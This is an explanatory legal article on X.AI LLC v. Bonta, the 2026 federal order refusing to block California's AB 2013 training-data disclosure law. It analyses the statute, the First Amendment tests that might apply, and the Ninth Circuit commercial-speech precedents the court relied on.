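# X.AI LLC v. Bonta: the First Amendment ruling on California's training-data disclosure law

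## What does the California law require, and what did xAI ask the court to do?

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit about a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The plaintiff, xAI, was founded by Elon Musk and makes the chatbot Grok. The defendant is Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General. xAI argues, among other things, that California is compelling it to speak, which the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech generally forbids. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, refused to block the law while the case continues, though he did not hold that the law is valid. He held that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that a court requires before it will block a law so early in a case.

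Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or audio. Developers train it by running very large collections of existing material, called datasets, through a model, which adjusts itself to the patterns in them. Both sides of the case think the choice of data matters enormously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators, opens with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out." In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote that models are only as good as their training, and the training only as good as the data. The legislators concluded that people choosing an AI product should know what went into it, while xAI concluded that this information should be kept from its rivals.

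### Who must publish, and what

The law, which lawyers still call AB 2013, began as Assembly Bill 2013, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin. The governor signed it on 28 September 2024. It added section 3110 to the state's Civil Code, which defines the terms, and section 3111, which imposes the duty to publish. *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) defines a "developer" as any person, partnership, corporation or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for members of the public to use. A developer that makes a generative system publicly available to Californians, even for free, must post documentation about the system's training data on its own website. The text has no size threshold and no general exception for models that anyone can download (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training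 data?*, 2026).

"Substantially modifies" covers any new version or update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more targeted dataset). So a firm that fine-tunes another company's model and offers the result to the public may have to provide its own summary. The duty does not apply to systems that a company offers only to its affiliates, or a hospital only to its medical staff, because the act's definition of the public excludes those users.

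Developers had to post the documentation by 1 January 2026, and since then they have had to post it before each new release or substantial modification. The law also covers systems released on or after 1 January 2022. That includes every model xAI has released, because the company began developing models in the spring of 2023. It released Grok-1 that November and had released Grok-4 by July 2025.

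Industry groups had asked the legislature to exempt products already in use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff saw no reason for a consumer-protection law to exclude products consumers already had, but conceded that a developer might have no record of when it first and last used a dataset. A June 2024 draft, set out in the committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), let developers of older systems rely on whatever information was reasonably available to them. The enacted law has no such allowance, but it requires developers to disclose only when they first used a dataset, not when they last used it.

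At the centre of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets. It must address twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- **Origin.** The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, state whether it bought or licensed them, and give the period over which the data were collected, with a notice if collection is still going on.
- **Make-up.** It must give the number of data points and describe their types. For labelled data that means the types of labels; for unlabelled data, the general characteristics.
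- **Legal status.** It must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent or are entirely in the public domain, whether they include personal information, and whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning information about groups of consumers with the individual identities removed.
- **Use.** It must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, state whether it cleaned or otherwise modified the data and why, give the dates on which it first used them, and disclose any use of synthetic data, which is artificial data that a process generates from real "seed" data.

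The practical question behind the lawsuit is how much detail the act requires, and its text can support either a brief summary or a detailed one. Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing. Half of the topics begin with "whether", and a developer could read most of those as yes-or-no questions. The list does not expressly require developers to disclose the datasets themselves or to catalogue individual works. But the act twice introduces its requirements with "including, but not limited to" or a near variant, and it never defines "dataset", "data point" or "high-level". xAI complained that it could not tell whether a sufficient summary would be 100 words or 100 pages long.

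The drafting history supports the shorter reading. Assemblymember Irwin's bill at first required a description of each dataset. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill with an amendment that replaced those descriptions with a high-level summary of the datasets as a whole. Staff explained that even if no single item was proprietary, the items together could let competitors infer exactly what data a developer had used. Legislators later removed a requirement to publish sample values from the data, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. This history doesn't establish how long a summary must be, but it does show that the legislature considered the risk from competitors and meant the word "high-level" to address it.

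A developer need not publish anything about three kinds of system. The first two are systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, such as one that detects network intrusions, and systems whose sole purpose is the operation of aircraft in the national airspace. The third is systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and made available only to a federal entity. A general-purpose chatbot that is open to the public, like Grok, fits none of these, even if some of its users work in security or defence.

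### How California can enforce a law that sets no penalty

Section 3111 sets no fine, names no enforcement agency and gives nobody an express right to sue. The committee's staff predicted in April 2024 that enforcement "will likely occur" through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of AB 2013 could count as one. Industry groups wanted a clause ruling out private suits, but staff saw no need for it, and the enacted text has none. According to *Countdown to 2026*, a note on the new duties by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the Unfair Competition Law allows both public and private enforcement, although a private plaintiff would have to meet its standards of harm.

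The act does not specify this enforcement route, which legislative staff predicted, but the state has prepared to use it. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department, which Bonta heads, asked for money from the fund attached to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty. In court, the state would not promise to refrain from enforcing the act against xAI.

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a real injury that the defendant's conduct causes and that a ruling could cure. California argued that xAI lacked standing. xAI had published a limited disclosure on 30 December 2025 and plainly wanted to disclose no more. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the fullest press account of the decision, reports that Judge Bernal found xAI had standing because this conduct, together with the state's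 refusal to rule out enforcement, exposed the company to a credible threat of enforcement.

### From the complaint to the order

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims:

- **Speech.** California is violating the First Amendment by compelling xAI to publish statements about its datasets that it would rather not make.
- **Taking of property.** The disclosures would destroy xAI's trade secrets, and so take its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.
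- **Vagueness.** The law leaves developers to guess which datasets it covers and how much they must disclose, which offends the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

On 16 January 2026, xAI moved for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop Bonta and his staff from enforcing the law until the case ended. xAI brought its speech and property claims as applied, meaning that the law is unconstitutional when the state enforces it against xAI. It argued that the law was vague both as applied and on its face, meaning in general. But Judge Bernal understood xAI to be bringing only an as-applied challenge. He therefore declined to answer one question in its vagueness argument, whether a developer must report on systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not alleged that it had any.

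California filed its opposition on 2 February. On the same day SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it was acquiring xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion. The company has been part of SpaceX for most of the litigation, though the case still carries xAI's name.

Judge Bernal heard argument on 23 February and then asked the state for a further filing, which it submitted on 27 February. xAI responded on 2 March. According to Law360's running log of the case, *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026), the company complained that the state had still not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement action.

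The court issued its order two days later, on Wednesday 4 March 2026. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quoted the decision at 23:28 GMT that day, and the formal citation in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) gives the same date. Many accounts date the order to 5 March, including Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), which refers to a Thursday order. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, which heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings during the appeal, but developers must still comply with the law.

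### What a preliminary injunction takes

A preliminary injunction gives a plaintiff some of what it wants before trial, often before the parties have exchanged much evidence, so courts require a strong showing. xAI's motion listed four requirements. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success on the merits, meaning that it will probably win, and a substantial threat of irreparable injury, which is harm that a later victory could not undo. It must also show that this injury outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the state, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

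Judge Bernal considered only the first requirement, likelihood of success. He called it a "threshold inquiry", and a plaintiff who fails it gets no injunction however strong the rest of its showing. In a constitutional case, the other requirements depend on the first. xAI's main argument for irreparable injury was that any violation of constitutional rights is such an injury, "no matter how brief the violation", but this helps only a plaintiff who has already shown a probable violation. xAI also pointed to more ordinary harms, namely the exposure of its trade secrets to rivals and the cost of cataloguing years of datasets. But even large and permanent harm does not entitle a company to an injunction against a law that it has not shown to be probably unconstitutional.

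A judge who denies a preliminary injunction may think that the law is probably valid, or only that the plaintiff has not yet proved it probably invalid. The best public source for the text of this decision is a long set of extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, under the headline *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. The headline goes further than the judge did in the extracts. He credited xAI with a distinct possibility of success but, on whether it was likely to win, wrote that the information before him was "insufficient to come to such a conclusion at this stage". A plaintiff with a one-in-three chance, for example, has a distinct possibility of winning but is not likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, correctly says that the court did not endorse the law's constitutionality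 and held only that xAI had not met a demanding standard for emergency relief.

### Three levels of First Amendment review

Before deciding whether xAI was likely to win its speech claim, Judge Bernal had to decide how strictly to review the law. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what not to say as well as what to say, so the government must justify a law that compels speech just as it must justify a ban. How strong the justification must be depends on the kind of law and the kind of speech. The parties fought over which test to apply because that choice often largely determines the result.

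*Strict scrutiny* is the most demanding test. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, not just a useful aim, and it will usually fail if the state could have achieved that aim while interfering less with speech. Courts apply this test to most content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its message or subject. They are even more suspicious of viewpoint-based laws, which favour or disfavour a particular opinion. xAI argued that AB 2013 was both content-based and viewpoint-based, so strict scrutiny should apply.

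The *Central Hudson test* is named after a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. It applies intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which courts protect less strongly than other speech because it is closely tied to a commercial transaction. In Judge Bernal's wording, the state must establish that the law directly advances "a substantial governmental interest" and that the means are not "more extensive than necessary." A substantial interest is easier to show than a compelling one, but the state must still defend the law's usefulness and breadth. xAI attacked AB 2013 on both, arguing that consumers would learn nothing of value from the summaries and that performance tests would serve them better.

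The *Zauderer test*, the most lenient, comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It applies only to compelled disclosures, not to bans on speech. The disclosure must be, in Judge Bernal's paraphrase, "purely factual, noncontroversial, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome." If it is, the state needs to show little more than a reasonable connection between the disclosure and a legitimate purpose, because a seller loses little by having to add accurate facts about its own product. PPC Land, which is reliable on most of the decision, wrongly calls Zauderer the stricter of the two commercial tests.

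### The order's path

Judge Bernal decided the speech claim in four steps, first asking whether AB 2013 is content-based. According to PPC Land, he read the law as a direct disclosure requirement, which makes a company address the public, rather than a duty to file reports with the government. That reading favoured xAI at this stage, because the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* generally subjects direct disclosure requirements to strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

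The judge then found that the case fell within the exception to strict scrutiny, the hardest test in First Amendment law, because the summaries are probably commercial speech. They give people information they can use to choose among the AI models on the market. This step helped California the most of the four, because the state would otherwise have had to defend AB 2013 under strict scrutiny.

The judge then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech, Zauderer and Central Hudson. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find that the disclosures meet the conditions of Zauderer. But the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside the regulation of misleading advertising, and AB 2013 does not regulate advertising. He therefore applied Central Hudson, which is harder for the state to meet.

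Under that test, the judge was unpersuaded by xAI's argument that the summaries are useless to consumers. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything from them. But he accepted that evidence might later show that the summaries are of limited use, or that the law is broader than its purpose requires. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him on this point: "It simply remains to be seen." Because the question was still open, he could not find that xAI was likely to win.

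## Does the law discriminate by content or viewpoint, as xAI claimed?

xAI's case for strict scrutiny rested on two charges, that AB 2013 is content-based and that it is viewpoint-based. Judge Bernal treated the law as content-based. He did not accept that it takes sides.

### Why a list of facts counts as speech

xAI's motion cited two Supreme Court cases to argue that a summary of datasets counts as speech, even though the company isn't being asked to profess a belief. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not force the private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to include a group whose message they did not want to carry. The justices wrote that a speaker's freedom to choose its message extends to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid", a phrase xAI quoted early in its argument.

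*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) is closer to the AI case because the compelled statement was a number. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of their past collections had reached the charities. The Court struck down the requirement even though the figure was true and donors might well have wanted it, reasoning that making people say what they would otherwise leave out "necessarily alters the content of the speech". On that reasoning, a law can be content-based even if everything it makes a company say is accurate and useful.

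xAI's motion omits a limit on *Riley*. The Court was willing to assume that the percentage, taken alone, was commercial speech. It applied the stricter test because the fundraiser had to state the figure during an appeal for a cause, which the First Amendment fully protects, and the two were too entangled to separate. Dataset information posted on a company's website does not interrupt such an appeal. *Riley* therefore supports xAI's claim that AB 2013 is content-based, but it gives much less support to the claim that strict scrutiny must follow.

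### The pregnancy-centre notices

xAI also relied on a case that California had lost. A 2015 state law required licensed clinics that served pregnant women to post a notice saying that California offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a telephone number to call. Unlicensed centres had to announce that they had no medical licence. Many of the centres existed to persuade women not to have abortions. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually shortened to *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that both notices probably violated the First Amendment. The notice for licensed clinics was content-based because it made them recite a government script, and the script promoted the very thing they opposed.

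xAI's motion overstates the decision when it says the Court held that the clinic notice triggered strict scrutiny. The majority said that content-based laws ordinarily face strict scrutiny, and it refused to create a general exception for speech by professionals. But it found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to apply strict scrutiny.

The majority also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". AB 2013 looks more like those disclosures than like the clinic notice. A developer writes the summary in its own words and describes its own product, whereas the clinics had to post the state's words about services that somebody else provided.

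How much room this leaves depends on what "uncontroversial" means. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write that after *NIFLA* a company can argue that even a factual disclosure should lose lenient treatment if its topic is controversial. That gives xAI a reason beyond its viewpoint claim to present training data as a political subject.

### What the judge conceded on content

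xAI's argument that AB 2013 is content-based is short. The law makes the company publish particular information about its models, information it does not want to convey, just as the laws in *Riley* and *NIFLA* made others do. The company added *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision against a California law on social-media companies' reports. Judge Bernal's starting point was close to xAI's, as both PPC Land and Sokhansanj and Arnold read the order: strict scrutiny, unless the speech is commercial.

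The concession weakens California's case less than it might seem. Any law that requires a disclosure must specify what to disclose, so by this reasoning a law requiring an ingredient list on a packet of biscuits is content-based too. If that alone were enough for strict scrutiny, many labeling requirements would be at risk of being struck down. The accusation of viewpoint discrimination is more serious, because viewpoint discrimination means using state power to help one side of an argument.

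### Do the exemptions favour some ideas?

xAI found its first evidence of favouritism in the law's exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems, which depend on a system's purpose. The company argued that California had judged some ideas (the training data of security, aviation and military models) important enough to stay secret, and others (the training data of a creative-writing model, for example) not.

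xAI's argument is weak where it moves from purpose to viewpoint. For that step it cited *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a Supreme Court case about billboards. The Court warned there that a legislature cannot disguise a distinction by subject matter as one by "function or purpose". But a distinction by subject matter is content-based, and xAI already had a good argument that AB 2013 is content-based. To show viewpoint discrimination, it needed to show that the law treats opposing opinions differently. AB 2013 exempts a program that only detects network intrusions and covers a chatbot that is open to the public, regardless of the program makers' beliefs or the chatbot's political leaning.

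The evidence of viewpoint discrimination was stronger in *NIFLA*. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, thought the clinic law appeared to discriminate by viewpoint because its requirements and exemptions seemed to single out centres that opposed abortion. In its motion, xAI does not identify any opinion that the developers covered by AB 2013 share and the exempt ones lack.

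The exemptions have more innocent explanations. A defence system available only to a federal entity has no ordinary consumers to inform. Publishing the training data of a security tool might help the people it is supposed to stop. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in April 2024 exempted only security systems, and the other two exemptions were in the text by mid-June. Adding exemptions in stages looks more like accommodating special cases than favoring some ideas over others.

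xAI has a better use for the same clauses elsewhere in its motion. In its property claim it argues that California would not have exempted these systems unless it knew that information about training data was valuable and confidential. They could also matter to the fit between the law and its purpose, since a law with large gaps may not really serve the aim that the state gives for it. Neither point shows that the state prefers an opinion. The extracts from the order on The Volokh Conspiracy contain no reply to the exemptions argument, and neither PPC Land nor Sokhansanj and Arnold report one.

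### Was the law meant to change what Grok says?

xAI's better viewpoint argument was about motive. Its lawyers quoted two phrases from the Senate floor analysis of 20 August 2024, a briefing that staff write for senators before a vote. One was that transparency would help "identify and mitigate biases". The other referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The lawyers inferred that California wanted to expose data it disapproved of. A model's answers depend on its training data, so pressure on the data would become pressure on the viewpoints in Grok's answers.

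xAI supported this with two Supreme Court decisions. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social-media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether either law was valid, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of a doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing, and drug companies from using them that way, unless the doctor agreed. The Court struck it down, relying partly on the legislature's findings that drug companies' marketing was one-sided and at odds with the state's goals. xAI quoted a sentence from *Sorrell* about the legislature's "expressed statement of purpose", substituting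 AB 2013 for Vermont's law.

Both analogies are loose. The Texas law would have overridden platforms' decisions about which posts to carry, while AB 2013 does not restrict what xAI trains Grok on or how Grok answers. Vermont's legislature had enacted its findings along with the law, whereas xAI conceded in its motion that AB 2013 "lacks a statement of purpose", so its lawyers had to look for one in staff papers.

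Judge Bernal first addressed the phrase about data "riddled with" biases. He wrote that it came from the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill, not from a legislator's statement or the text of the law. He was right, as the Senate Judiciary Committee had printed the same passage in June 2024 under stakeholders' positions. The federation's full letter shows that it was worried about AI systems that decide whom to hire or how well an employee is performing, not about political slant.

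The other phrase is harder to dismiss because legislative staff wrote it in their own voice. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which a nonprofit and its allies filed on California's side of the appeal, quotes the staff's statement that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". Staff also mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), other problematic outputs, privacy and copyright. The Judiciary Committee's staff had written the same sentence two months earlier. The published extracts show the judge answering only xAI's other quotation, which came from a lobby group.

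He could correctly say that staff are not legislators, but this would not help California much. PPC Land reports that the court, in its order, credited the legislature itself with wanting Californians to "make informed decisions about the AI systems they purchase and engage with". That wording matches the synopsis by the Assembly committee's staff. If a staff paper is good evidence that the legislature cared about consumer choice, another staff paper is some evidence that it cared about bias.

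### What "bias" meant

A stronger answer for California is that a state can care about bias without favouring an opinion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argue that bias here is a technical flaw. A model that predicts traffic from weekday journeys alone will be wrong about weekends, and a diagnostic model trained only on scans of older patients may miss dangerous symptoms in younger ones. The staff papers mostly fit this reading. The Assembly committee's staff discussed bias as one of the risks of synthetic data, alongside models that do well in tests but fail in real use. In her statement on the bill, Assemblymember Irwin discussed consumer confidence and comparing products, but not bias. The word "bias" does not appear in the enacted law, which CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) reproduces, and none of the twelve topics requires a developer to assess whether its data are fair or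 which way they lean.

The brief is advocacy, and the technical reading does not cover everything. According to the brief, xAI's lawyers now describe the concern with bias as a matter of "political correctness" and editorial freedom. That argument has some force, because no engineering test can settle whether a chatbot's answers on immigration are slanted when people disagree about what an unslanted answer would be. But it is hard to reconcile with xAI's own motion, in which the company told the court that it tests its models for political bias and publishes the results to help consumers trust them. If xAI thinks its customers should know about political bias in its product, the state does not take a side merely by letting them look for it in the training data.

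Judge Bernal largely agreed. He saw "nothing political" in a consumer wanting to know whether a developer had used certain medical or scientific data. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to choose or avoid models because of perceived political bias, but he called that one of many possible measures for judging a model, and one that buyers are entitled to consider. He found nothing in the law to suggest that California is trying to influence outputs or plans to "regulate or censor" models because of their data.

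This is persuasive about the text but leaves out indirect pressure. In the vagueness section of its motion, xAI warned that developers might drop datasets they feared California would consider too biased. That could happen, since disclosure laws often work partly by embarrassing companies into changing their products. The brief for California openly expresses the hope that these summaries will help to protect children and public health. Still, AB 2013 lets the state act against a developer for what it fails to publish, not for what it used in training. If customers leave after reading a summary, the pressure comes from them rather than the state. To show viewpoint discrimination, xAI would need evidence that legislators wanted to push models towards particular opinions, and two phrases from a staff briefing are weak evidence of that.

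### How a content-based law can avoid strict scrutiny

The law was still content-based, but it could escape strict scrutiny if the speech was commercial. Rules about commercial speech nearly always depend on content; requiring lenders to state their interest rates, for example, singles out speech about interest rates. Courts tolerate this because they value commercial speech largely for the information it gives buyers. Judge Bernal quoted precedent on "the consumer's interest in the free flow of commercial information". Factual disclosures add to that flow, unlike bans on truthful advertising. The brief for California quotes the law professor Robert Post, who goes further and argues that a commercial speaker's autonomy is not at stake, but xAI disagrees.

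If xAI had shown that AB 2013 probably discriminates by viewpoint, California might not have been able to save the law by calling the summaries commercial speech. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), which xAI cited, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks because it favoured some viewpoints over others, even though businesses use trademarks to sell things. And in *Sorrell* the Court said that Vermont's law would fail under either the commercial-speech test or a stricter one. Because xAI had not shown that viewpoint discrimination was probable, its case for strict scrutiny depended on whether the summaries are commercial speech.

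## Is a summary of training data commercial speech?

The Supreme Court usually defines commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as a shop sign offering eggs at four dollars a dozen. A web page explaining where a chatbot's training data came from doesn't fit that definition because it proposes no transaction. If Judge Bernal had applied only the definition, California would have had to defend AB 2013 under strict scrutiny. He looked beyond it because the Ninth Circuit has long treated some speech outside the definition as commercial. The dispute is about how far that practice extends, and two Ninth Circuit decisions, from 2024 and 2025, support different answers.

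### A test made for advertisements

The Supreme Court's main guidance for doubtful cases comes from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983). A contraceptive manufacturer wanted to mail unsolicited advertisements to the public, which a federal law restricted. Some were pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning, so the company argued that they were educational and deserved full protection. The Court classified them as commercial speech based on the combination of three factors, now called the Bolger factors: the company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to particular products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court added that speech can be commercial without all three.

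The definition and the factors suit speech a company chooses to make better than speech the government requires. An AB 2013 summary refers to a particular product, but it isn't an advertisement, and xAI publishes one because the law requires it. A shop's warning that a product may cause cancer is also required by law and isn't an advertisement, yet courts treat such warnings as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit therefore starts with the definition and then looks for a "common-sense distinction" between commercial speech and other kinds, which gives judges a lot of discretion.

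### The reports on hate speech

California enacted AB 587 in September 2022. It required social-media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year for publication. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined each of five kinds of content, and include any definitions: racism or hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances. The company also had to describe its policies on each kind, count the posts it had flagged and acted on, and say how many of its decisions it had reversed on appeal. A company that left out material information faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

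X Corp., Musk's social-media company, sued to block AB 587. The trial judge refused, although he thought the reports the law required did not easily fit the definition of commercial speech. A unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed him in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports proposed no transaction, were not advertisements and served no economic motive. He accepted that the Ninth Circuit had sometimes treated solicitations aimed at individuals, contract negotiations and warnings on retail products as commercial speech, even though they fell outside the definition. All of that speech, he wrote, "communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction." But he called these exceptions limited and held that AB 587's reports went further.

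Judge Smith thought the reports required by AB 587 went beyond commercial speech because a company that reports how it defines hate speech reveals what it thinks hate speech is. His examples included whether a post citing rhetoric from campus protests is hate speech, and whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. AB 587 did not require a company to have a policy on these topics, and a company without one could say so, but he did not think that changed the nature of the speech. He said the terms of service themselves may be commercial speech, though X Corp. had not appealed the requirement to post them.

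California argued that the reports were only a transparency measure. Judge Smith replied that the question was "transparency into what?" He also rejected the idea that speech is commercial whenever it might help a customer decide whether to use a platform. By that logic, he wrote, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some customers would want to know them. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, saw this as a departure from a trend. He thought the Supreme Court had increasingly signalled that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial.

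Because the reports were not commercial speech, strict scrutiny applied, and California did not argue that they could survive it.

### Oregon's drug-price reports

A year later, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the case that Judge Bernal relied on. It concerned a 2018 Oregon law on prescription drug prices. The disputed part applies to a drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, and that has risen in price by at least 10 percent in the past calendar year. The manufacturer must report the increase to a state agency, along with the drug's sales revenue, its profit, its manufacturing and marketing costs, any generic versions and the ten highest prices paid abroad. It must also report the factors that contributed to the increase. For several years, a state regulation required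 that explanation to be a narrative covering all major financial and nonfinancial factors.

The agency posts the reports on its website but may not post a trade secret unless the public interest requires disclosure. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to PhRMA, the industry association that brought the case, and the agency had never published one.

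PhRMA argued that Oregon's reporting requirement compelled speech, and the trial judge held the requirement unconstitutional. Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung, reversed him. She distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public or its customers from laws that make it report to the government, which may then publish the information. Laws of the first kind face strict scrutiny if they compel a particular message, unless the speech is commercial. For reports to the government, Judge Koh would have preferred to apply strict scrutiny only where the state demands a political or ideological statement. Otherwise, she warned, even the routine tax form on which charities describe their finances would probably face strict scrutiny. But she did not adopt her preferred rule, because Oregon won even if its reports were treated like direct disclosures.

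Oregon won because Judge Koh found that the reports were commercial speech. She cited earlier Ninth Circuit cases in which nobody was proposing a sale. San Francisco landlords had to give tenants the contact details of tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout, and shops in Berkeley had to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation from mobile phones. She wrote that the court had applied the commercial-speech rules in both cases because the disclosures gave people information about their actual or potential transactions. Oregon's reports did the same, since they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market, and the legislature had said it wanted to help buyers negotiate.

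She distinguished AB 587 by asking whether the compelled information meant anything apart from a sale. People argue about what counts as hate speech whether or not they use X, but a manufacturer's distribution costs make little sense apart from the drug it distributes. She held that political controversy over drug prices did not make facts about them noncommercial, just as the pamphlets in *Bolger* remained commercial although they discussed family planning. She also found it irrelevant that the reports might reveal a company's internal decisions. Companies already have to explain to investors, for example, what their executive pay is designed to reward.

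Judge Koh left open whether the lenient Zauderer test applied, because Oregon's law passed the stricter Central Hudson test. She accepted that Oregon had a substantial interest, beyond satisfying consumers' curiosity, in fair bargaining in a market where sellers know much more than buyers. Oregon is a major buyer; its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in two public health programmes. She thought it common sense that publishing information about prices and costs would narrow that gap in knowledge. She did not ask for data showing that prices would fall, since Oregon had never claimed that the reports would directly lower them.

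PhRMA's only argument about breadth was that the law covered too few companies, because it left out others in the supply chain. Judge Koh answered that a state may deal with a problem piece by piece. She also counted it in Oregon's favour that the state, not the manufacturers, published the information.

### Judge Bea's dissent

Judge Carlos Bea thought that prices, sales revenue and the time a drug had been on the market were factual commercial information, and that Oregon could probably require their disclosure without violating the First Amendment. He objected to requiring disclosure of what he called pricing strategy, which included costs, profits and the reasons for an increase. He wrote that sellers do not propose a sale by explaining how they arrived at the price. Someone buying a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to reveal how Ford's managers think competitors will price theirs.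 He would have asked whether the compelled content, whatever its form, resembles what people otherwise disclose when they propose a transaction.

He also accused the majority of effectively overruling *X Corp.*, although one Ninth Circuit panel may not overrule another panel's decision. The platforms' reports described how companies ran their own services and would not have existed without those services, so by the majority's reasoning they should have been commercial speech too. He did not trust judges' common sense to separate political subjects from economic ones. For example, in a Gallup survey before the 2024 presidential election, 47 percent of respondents said lower drug costs were among the most important issues for their vote.

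The majority's distinction works well for figures such as revenue but is less convincing for the reasons behind a price increase, since a manufacturer's honest explanation could include its opinion of government policy. On that point, Judge Koh relied on Oregon's assurance in court that a plain list, such as supply costs, research costs and investor return, would be enough.

The judges split the same way in the Ninth Circuit's *Order on Petition for Rehearing* (2025), with Judges Koh and Sung voting against rehearing and Judge Bea voting for it. PhRMA has since petitioned the Supreme Court for review, according to Georgetown Law. Both Ninth Circuit decisions bound Judge Bernal, so he had to decide which of them AB 2013 more closely resembled.

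### Where Judge Bernal placed AB 2013

He grouped A.B. 2013 with Oregon's law. In the extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, he quoted the passage from *Stolfi* about giving parties information about their "actual or potential" transactions, and wrote, "That is precisely what A.B. 2013 does." The potential transaction is the choice of one AI model over others.

In his example, a buyer asks about medical data to learn whether the training was comprehensive enough for the model to be reliable for the intended use. A clinic comparing two chatbots might ask this, and the answer would describe the product without revealing the developer's views on medicine. Under AB 587, by contrast, the answer to a customer's question about hate speech would have been the company's opinion.

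The example matters because the rest of his reasoning comes close to something the Ninth Circuit had rejected. If the summaries were commercial only because they help people choose a model, a list of xAI managers' political affiliations would be commercial too. *Stolfi* adds the missing condition that the information have no independent expressive meaning outside the transaction. The number of data points in a dataset and the dates on which a developer collected it easily meet that condition. The sources of the data are a harder case, because people who will never use Grok argue about whether AI companies should train on copyrighted books or private posts. Still, a developer can state that a dataset contains copyrighted works without taking a position in that argument, just as a manufacturer can state a drug's price without taking a position on health policy.

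The wording of the test also loosened between the two decisions. In *X Corp.* the court described speech that communicates the *terms* of a transaction. *Stolfi* quoted that phrase but then described the earlier cases as giving parties *information about* a transaction, and Judge Bernal used the looser version. Training data are not a term of a contract with xAI in the way that a price is. But the Ninth Circuit can't have meant "terms" literally, because Judge Smith himself listed the warnings about mobile phone radiation among disclosures that communicate terms, and radiation isn't a contract term in that sense either.

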